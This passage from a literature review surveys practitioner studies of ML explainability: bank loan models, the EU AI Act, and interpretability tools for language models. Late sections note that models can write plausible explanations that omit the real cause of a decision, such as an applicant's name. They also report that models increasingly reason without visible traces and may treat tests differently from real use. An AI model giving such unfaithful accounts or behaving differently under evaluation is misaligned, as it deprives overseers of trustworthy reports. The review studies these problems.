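Hong and colleagues found a much stronger demand for explanations. A very large proportion of their participants gave legal compliance as a main reason for interpretability. Every participant in healthcare and finance said that without an explanation a person could not reconsider a decision or learn from the model. One healthcare data scientist's team expected all its predictive models to come with some form of explanation.

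The two studies disagree less about probing. Hopkins and Booth present their interviewees' optimism about it as a departure from Hong and colleagues' findings, but some of Hong and colleagues' participants were also optimistic. The design manager who worried about layers of assumptions, for example, wanted to "perturb" the black box and ask what it would do in a given scenario, rather than turn it into a glass box.

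Recruitment probably explains much of the remaining difference. Hong and colleagues chose people for their involvement with interpretability. Hopkins and Booth instead looked for a variety of organizations and asked about machine learning in general, so they could also reach people who rarely thought about interpretability.

Stakes also explain some of the difference between the two studies. Eight of Hong and colleagues' 22 participants worked in finance or healthcare, while Hopkins and Booth interviewed nobody at a bank and only one person in human healthcare. However, perceived stakes seem to matter more than actual ones. The executive in human diagnostics saw no need for explanations, while the data scientist in pet diagnostics thought they were needed.

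The pet company was also far richer, so budget might have been the real cause. Hopkins and Booth name eight people who were ambivalent about explanations for black boxes and four who were deeply worried about black boxes. They also estimate each company's resources, so the two groups can be compared on that basis.

| Company's resources | Ambivalent | Deeply worried |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (about 100 engineers) | 1 | 1 |
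| Second highest | 1 | 0 |
| Third highest | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest (usually under 15 employees) | 2 | 1 |
| Not rated (investor) | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are tiny, but people at poorer companies did not appear to worry less. Budget had a clearer effect on what people could do. Several companies wanted to invest in explanations but found them too expensive, especially as the tools were still "researchy". Four interviewees could not afford to train several models for comparison. A small company's lack of interpretability work is therefore poor evidence that its developers don't care.

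### Who asks for explanations

Habiba and colleagues asked 14 practitioners what they meant by explainability and where the need for it came from. Half traced it to users, clients or business decisions. Four named law and regulation, three named ethics and safety, and three named risk management, which included a company's internal standards. The researchers listed one under data scientists' own needs. Four people gave reasons in two of these groups.

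Nine of the 14 worked for companies that supply AI systems to others, which helps explain why clients came up so often and why communication was the most common obstacle.

| Obstacle | Participants (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Communicating with non-technical people | 10 |
| Lack of standard approaches | 7 |
| Understanding black-box models | 6 |
| Balancing explainability with other qualities | 5 |
| Winning the trust of clients and users | 5 |
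| Limited resources | 3 |

The first two obstacles reinforce each other. Practitioners often used SHAP or LIME with technical and legal colleagues, but they had no standard method for end users and worked out an approach case by case. One data scientist said that the lack of ready-made tools often meant building a custom one. Each team then has to find out for itself what its clients can follow. An AI safety expert suggested giving users measures of performance and robustness that they could understand, since a model's inner workings might overwhelm them. Like probing, this describes what the model does but not how it does it.

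Only three participants mentioned limited resources, and they were thinking of large systems that have to explain many predictions in real time. A startup that can't afford to build an explanation interface has a different problem. The study included few small companies working on their own products, so the low count doesn't show that limited resources are a minor obstacle in general. Habiba and colleagues also told participants the subject in advance and showed them slides about it, which probably attracted people whose employers already took explainability seriously.

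### What practitioners give up for explainability

When Habiba and colleagues asked directly about trade-offs, security and privacy came up most often, mentioned by nine of the 14. Seven mentioned accuracy, and six mentioned performance and resources, such as slower systems and higher running costs. Two said the balance depended on the application. For instance, accuracy can come first in an internet search engine, while a system that uses private data may need to be explainable even if that makes it less accurate.

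One data scientist gave the example of a model that detects car insurance fraud. If the insurer explains in detail why a claim looks fraudulent, fraudsters can learn how to avoid detection. But an honest customer whose claim is refused has a legitimate interest in knowing why, and the data scientist accepted that the insurer might have to give some explanation.

The severity of this conflict depends on who receives the explanation. The insurer could show its investigators every feature that raised the score and tell the customer only which parts of the claim need more evidence. The investigators would get the detail they need to catch a mistaken accusation, and a fraudster would learn much less. A team that treats explainability as a single quantity to increase or decrease could miss this solution.

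The accuracy trade-off is less certain than the participants suggested. One data scientist said that "better explainability leads to poor results", but the dispute over Rudin's argument shows that this depends on the data. Habiba and colleagues collected opinions and did not compare models. If a team believes that interpretability always reduces accuracy, it may never train the interpretable model that would test this belief.

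### A threshold or a trade-off in finance

*Trade-offs in Financial AI*, published in February 2026, reports a study in which 20 finance professionals ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained their rankings. The researchers used the rankings to start a discussion and did not report how many people put each item first. Most participants worked in Europe. The appendix describes only two of the 20 as developers, so the study is better evidence about the demands developers face than about developers' own priorities.

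Participants treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. A system that gave wrong answers was worthless to them however good its explanations were, and a system that broke the rules could not be deployed. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, and one put it last because a prototype already restricted the information it provided. A low rank could therefore mean either that a quality was unimportant or that it was assumed, which is a good reason not to average the rankings.

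Explainability was partly a minimum requirement that systems had to meet. A consultant who certified AI systems said that "you would just not get the approval" without it. Business staff could also set such a requirement. A developer at an Asian bank showed SHAP plots to business colleagues, who were used to regression coefficients and did not understand the plots. The developer sorted the effects by hand into linear, inverse and complex ones, which made sense to the business team. The model, which used unconventional data such as cash machine use and app logins, helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40 per cent.

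The study reports that, above the threshold, participants would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that was easier to explain. For example, a bank might choose a less accurate loan model if its reviewers will approve only a model whose refusals they can understand.

| Model | Accuracy score | Can reviewers follow its refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | No |
| B | 0.85 | Yes, after a day's training |
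| C | 0.84 | Yes, at once |

Model A does not meet the minimum requirement for explainability, so a higher score would not make it acceptable. Among the remaining models, the bank can weigh explainability against score by deciding whether Model B's extra 0.01 justifies a day's training for every reviewer.

The researchers call the relationship between accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding a "trilemma", which usually means that only two of three things are possible together, but their interviews describe systems that need all three. They also describe ease of understanding inconsistently, as a prerequisite in one place and as something people adjust within the limits of accuracy and compliance in another. Both descriptions fit if a system must reach a minimum level of ease of understanding and people can adjust it above that level.

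The threshold varied with risk and audience. The consultant who certified systems divided AI autonomy into four levels and demanded more rigorous explanations as the risk rose. A customer might need only "no, because your balance is too low", while an auditor tracing the same decision would need the technical steps behind it.

Computing demands and speed limited which explanations were practical. During development, one project manager was content to wait ten minutes or even overnight for a result. But staff using a finished system had targets to meet, and another manager thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour. A developer said that finding a counterfactual explanation can require "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A method that satisfies a bank's auditors might therefore be too slow for its call centre.

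### What European law requires

In the European Union, the most detailed new duties come from the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest rules cover high-risk uses, and Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as one of them. As of December 2026, those rules do not yet apply to credit models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

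The postponed rules include those that affect developers most directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* (2026) lists Articles 12, 13(1) and 14 among the design requirements with a grace period. These cover record-keeping, transparency to the organizations that use a system, and human oversight. Developers of high-risk systems will also have to prepare technical documentation, which the amendment makes easier for smaller companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

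Many existing models may be exempt from these duties. The amended Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a bank introduces a loan model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, the model could remain exempt. The clause does not specify whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change.

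The Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an Annex III system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that define the high-risk category, on which the article depends. People therefore probably can't rely on this right before December 2027.

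The Act places the duty to explain on the organization that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. A bank that builds its own loan model has to explain its own decisions, so the duty affects its developers through their employer. If the bank buys the model, Article 86 doesn't require the supplier to give the applicant an explanation, but the bank will need enough information from the supplier to give one. Article 86 doesn't prescribe a type of model or an explanation method. A SHAP chart might help the bank prepare its explanation, but the chart is unlikely to be clear and meaningful to an applicant who can't read it.

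Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The main candidate is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that two GDPR articles together already create a right to an explanation and take priority over the AI Act's version. The postponement therefore doesn't free lenders from every duty to explain automated decisions.

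### What practitioners believe the law requires

Practitioners' beliefs about the law range from too relaxed to possibly too strict. None of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees was directly concerned about having to provide explanations under the GDPR, although they used black-box models extensively. One listed company had spent more than six months of engineering time changing its data handling to comply with the GDPR, but its data engineer was not worried about a "right to an explanation".

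Some of them may have been right about their own products. A shop's shirt recommendation is not usually a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An automated system that rejects would-be tenants is more likely to make such decisions, even if an equally small company built it. Company size and the developer's sense of risk do not reliably indicate which rules apply.

Four participants in Habiba and colleagues' study described explainability as a legal requirement. Two worked in the car industry, one in insurance and one in demand forecasting, but the study does not identify the laws they meant. Habiba and colleagues write that the GDPR mandates a "right to explanation", but in 2021 Hopkins and Booth described this as a matter of debate.

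Two project managers in the finance study, both at the same bank, said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. The study cites no official rule to support this. The managers may have been describing a real restriction on certain models, their supervisors' preferences or their own bank's policy. The difference matters because a bank can change its own policy but not a regulator's rule.

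Developers' mistaken beliefs about regulation can shape the models they build. Those who think that regulators forbid neural networks will probably train a simpler model without checking how much accuracy they lose. Others, who think that no law requires explanations, may learn of the requirement only when a rejected applicant asks for one, after the model's features and type are fixed.

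## Interpretability work by developers of language-model systems

A bank that builds its own loan model can make refusals easier to explain by changing the features or switching to a GAM. It has fewer options if it uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most developers adapt a model that another company trained, or send text to it through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. They don't choose the model's architecture or most of its training data, and they can't inspect its internal numbers if the supplier keeps them secret.

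### What developers can still choose

Free text complicates the usual interpretability methods. A developer can score each feature of a loan model with 12 features, but a letter from an applicant has no fixed set of features. The developer could score each word, but "missed" means different things in "I missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment". The output is also text, so the developer has to decide which part of it to explain. The same letter can also produce different answers on different runs.

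Explanations can also be slow to produce. If LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of a letter and the language model takes two seconds to process each one in turn, explaining a single answer takes more than half an hour.

Developers still make several choices before release that affect how well people can understand the system:

- The task. The model could decide whether to grant a loan, or only summarise the application for a loan officer.
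- The data. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset, and can choose which documents the system retrieves for it.
- The prompt, which is the written instructions that the software sends with each input.
- The structure of the system. One call to the model could do everything, or the developers could divide the work between several calls, ordinary code and people.
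- The tests, including which inputs to try and what counts as a good answer.

Developers can structure the system to reintroduce an inherently interpretable model. Suppose a bank uses the language model only to extract an applicant's income, debts and late payments from a letter, and a GAM estimates the risk from those three figures. A loan officer can check the figures against the letter, and an engineer can read the GAM's curves. Nobody can follow how the language model found the figures, but its mistakes are easy to spot. The bank loses any information in the letter that doesn't fit the three fields. The bank addresses interpretability when it designs the system, even though it had no say in how the language model works.

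Domain experts can also take part early. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-person university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the paper's researchers spent 12 weeks with the team in 2025. Teaching experts supplied example conversations, and the team generated more data when the experts could not provide enough. The experts and developers wrote the criteria for a good answer together. Both groups and a language model then scored the chatbot's answers.

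The experts in this project contributed examples and standards, whereas experts working on a loan model might help choose features. The project's experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried that their knowledge would become training data. They took part partly because they trusted the institution, so trust between colleagues again existed before there was a finished model to explain. The criteria helped the team recognize bad answers but not explain why the chatbot had produced them.

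### SHAP and LIME for text

Developers of smaller text models still use the older methods. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, published in August 2025, is based on interviews with 15 of the 94 specialists contacted. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. The participant list has ten people from industry and five from universities, but the discussion of limitations gives the numbers as nine and six. The researchers considered only people with experience of explainability or interpretability, so the study can't show how many text developers ignore the subject.

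Thirteen of the 15 gave reasons that the researchers classed as justifying a model's outputs, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations. Five gave reasons classed as control, and four of them mentioned debugging. Bhatt and colleagues had found that engineers were the main users of explanations, mostly to check models. The two findings are compatible, because a team may adopt a method to reassure clients and then use it mainly for its own checks.

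Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven interviewees and an additional feature for five, while three had not considered it as either. The requirements were mostly in high-stakes areas such as finance and medicine. The study does not report when teams set them, so teams may have set even a main requirement after training.

Eight people used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods. The study also states that everyone used SHAP, LIME or both, which is consistent with the separate counts only if nobody used both. One interviewee in financial services used decision trees to classify text, so they didn't need a post-hoc method.

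Only four of the 15 found their methods sufficient for their goals. Asked about obstacles, the interviewees, mainly those from industry, described six kinds.

| Kind of obstacle | Examples |
|---|---|
| Concepts | Ambiguous terms, unclear regulations, explanations that clients cannot follow |
| Computing | High memory use, slow explanations, models too large for the usual methods |
| Performance | Lower accuracy from models designed to be explainable |
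| Evaluation | No agreed measures, and few human-written explanations to compare with |
| Software | Poorly maintained code libraries |
| Language and subject | Worse explanations outside English, and developers who don't know the subject |

Several of these concerns also appear in Hong and colleagues' interviews and Ashtari and colleagues' study of text practitioners. Those about the size of the model and the language of the text are newer. For example, a developer who can't read medical notes may not know whether the words SHAP highlights are sensible.

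Most of the interviewees' projects involved classification, such as detecting hate speech, so the study is better evidence about classifiers than about chatbots. It suggests that many tasks don't need a large language model. A team that sorts complaints into ten categories could train a small classifier, if it is accurate enough, and still use SHAP.

### Reading the data by hand

People who build large language models choose their data, but there is too much of it to read. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who, as part of this work, examined text datasets, including training examples, test questions and the models' own outputs.

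All ten named data quality as a challenge, but they shared no definition of it. Two competent people can disagree about whether an example conversation is good, and unlike with a classifier, there is no known label to settle the disagreement.

Without an agreed measure, everyone relied on looking at a handful of examples in a spreadsheet. One would read the first ten and perhaps some in the middle. Seven also wrote their own analysis code, but only two used graphical tools to explore data or interpret models.

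Participants liked spreadsheets because they were quick, flexible, familiar and easy to share. Sharing mattered because directors and legal staff also reviewed sensitive safety data. A lawyer who reads the same rows as the developer can object to a particular example without learning what a SHAP value means. In these reviews, a spreadsheet may build trust between colleagues better than a more sophisticated chart.

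People who built tools thought practitioners hadn't adopted better ones because the field was new and changing quickly. Those who trained or evaluated models said no tool suited their particular needs. But their needs overlapped, and six participants wanted a summary of a dataset's main features, so the second explanation is incomplete.

Someone who reads only a few examples can easily miss a problem. If one example in 100 is harmful, a person who reads ten at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). They would need to read about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The first ten rows of a spreadsheet may be even less informative than a random ten, because they could all come from the same source.

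Participants recognized that their checks were open to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what one already expects. Model developers said they looked at the training data only when the model's outputs surprised them. They examined it to diagnose faults, although it had been chosen long before.

Qian and colleagues worked at Google themselves and had built tools for exploring text data, so they had a professional interest in finding a need for such tools. A study of ten people at one company also can't show how other laboratories examine their data.

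### Finding the cause of a bad answer

Developers who call someone else's model are responsible for a system with several parts. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, most of whom used existing models through APIs. The practitioners could gather evidence that answers were bad but often could not use it to improve them. They couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document retrieval or the model was at fault. Hong and colleagues' participants described the same root cause problem, here in its language-model form.

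Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee. The system may have retrieved last year's price list, the prompt may have required such a short answer that the model left out a condition, or the model may have misread the table. The developer can replace the retrieved document with the current price list and run the question several times. If the answers become correct, retrieval was probably the cause. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the developer needs a record of what the system retrieved.

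Some developers do little testing before release. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) reports interviews with eight engineers. Those without a machine learning background often checked a prototype by hand, released it, and then relied on usage data and feedback, so their users may be the first to discover a fault.

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, looked more closely at how developers change prompts. They interviewed 16 developers, watched eight at work and surveyed 50. In the survey, 81 per cent often or always tried fixes after seeing unwanted behaviour, and 63 per cent debugged by reading the prompt. Reading the prompt can't reveal every fault, though. One developer's video-game agent, a program in which a model chooses the actions, had defects because the surrounding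 code included hidden levels in the information it gave the agent.

Developers also need to know whether their test examples represent real use. Of the developers who rated this need, 90 per cent had it often, but Liang and colleagues found that none of 72 tools addressed it. The share among all developers is probably lower, because only people who considered the broader task frequent or worth supporting rated the specific need.

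*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) reports, from interviews with 20 developers, that they learned how a model behaved by interacting with it. Even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form reliable mental models.

### Explanations that the model writes

A language model can also produce an explanation of its own answer, which a GAM cannot do. In Liang and colleagues' survey, 24 per cent of developers often or always used a model's explanations for debugging, and 31 per cent rarely or never did. Forty-one per cent said tool support for this task would be very or extremely helpful.

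A model's written explanation is more output from the model, not a record of the calculation that produced its answer. This is clearest when the explanation comes after the answer. In the experiment for *ExCritique*, published in November 2026, a model chose an answer to a question about an image and then wrote an explanation of its choice, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

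Reasoning a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the model uses the text it has already written to produce the next word. But that reasoning can leave out a factor that mattered, and the model may have been able to reach the answer without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists plausible but false ("hallucinated") explanations among the field's open problems.

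A developer can test a written reason by changing the input. Suppose a bank tries four versions of one loan application and gets the same decision each time it repeats a version.

| Name | Debts | Decision | Model's written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 1 | $20,000 | Refuse | The debts are too high |
| Name 1 | $10,000 | Refuse | The income is too low |
| Name 2 | $20,000 | Accept | The income is steady |
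| Name 2 | $10,000 | Accept | The income is steady |

Across the four cases, changing the name reverses the decision and halving the debts does not, yet none of the reasons mentions the name. Each reason looks sensible on its own, so a compliance officer who read only the first explanation would have learned nothing about the discrimination.

The formative interviews for *ExCritique* show how practitioners judge written explanations when they have thousands of them. The nine interviewees were five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors. All nine said automated scores, often from another model acting as a judge, were becoming popular. Industry participants used automated judges almost by default because they had little time and human ratings were usually impractical. Academic participants were more willing to collect human ratings, and one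 professor compared them with the automated scores on a small part of the data.

Participants had no single definition of a good explanation, but five considered factual accuracy a useful measure. They also found scores hard to interpret. One trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. This is a reasonable check on a few examples, but it misses errors that the person would also overlook. Another said that people usually inspected only a sample, which was "not very satisfactory".

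A bad explanation can score highly. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly described a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the expected answer was that they compete. The explanation got full marks on one metric because it mentioned both animals. Even a better metric of this kind would measure only whether the explanation fits the image and the answer, not whether it describes how the model reached the answer.

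### Analysing a model's internal computations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations. Researchers try to identify which parts of the network represent a concept or carry out a step in the computation, and then change those parts to see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic?* (2024) observes that people now use the term more loosely, for interpretability research in general.

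Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied how eight machine learning researchers and engineers used such a method. The model was CLIP, which matches images with text and is not a chatbot. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal numbers into simpler components, described each image roughly as

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's internal representation of the image, each v is the direction for one component, such as "woman" or "text", and each a is how active that component is. The constant b is the same for every image. Participants used a slider, m, to change a component's activity from a to a(1 + m). Setting m to −1 removed the component, and setting it to 1 doubled its activity.

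Participants first saw only which components had contributed to a wrong prediction, and then received the slider. In one task, words placed over a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. All eight participants corrected both errors, usually by suppressing a component they suspected.

The slider also seems to have changed what their trust was based on. Before using it, the two people who expressed strong trust relied on how plausible the explanation was. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. This is a better basis, because changing a component will often show that a plausible idea about it is mistaken.

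However, correcting a prediction doesn't require understanding it. One participant fixed the first error in four attempts without recognizing the problem or the component responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood how the slider worked. The data scientists who used SHAP without knowing what its values meant had a similar problem. Fixing one prediction can also make others worse. Suppressing "woman", for example, might correct one job prediction but cause errors in the labels of other photographs, so one participant wanted a score for the effect on the whole model.

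Labarta and colleagues chose errors with visible causes, so their results don't show that developers could correct subtler faults. They also always gave the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change in trust.

There is even less research on people who do mechanistic interpretability for a living. Davis (2025) interviewed one doctoral researcher and surveyed others for *Visualizing Interpretability*, but the only chart of survey results shows two responses. The interviewee worried that researchers were reluctant to try new tools.

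Access limits who can do this work. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* explains that nearly all these methods need a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, which suppliers of closed models don't release. Even with an open model, the experiments cost too much for most academic laboratories. Researchers have done the most detailed analyses on small models.

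Researchers also disagree about how useful the results have been. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes, but also scepticism or dismissal from outsiders. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports mounting concern within the field that much of the work has had little practical effect. It proposes judging the work by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability research. By that standard, finding a component for "text" would count for more if it led a team to change the model or delay its release.

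An AI laboratory could make such decisions at three points. During training, it could look for an unwanted concept and change the data. Before release, it could check whether a model that behaves well in tests internally represents them differently from real use. After a fault, it could look for the components responsible for it. Labarta and colleagues studied a research tool in short sessions, and Orgad and colleagues make an argument about evaluation, so neither work shows how often laboratories do any of this.

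A bank that calls a closed model through an API can't carry out these analyses itself. If the supplier publishes an internal analysis, it is the supplier's account of its own work, not an independent study. To rely on it, the bank has to trust the supplier's staff and procedures, much as the risk officer who couldn't read SHAP charts had to trust the developer.
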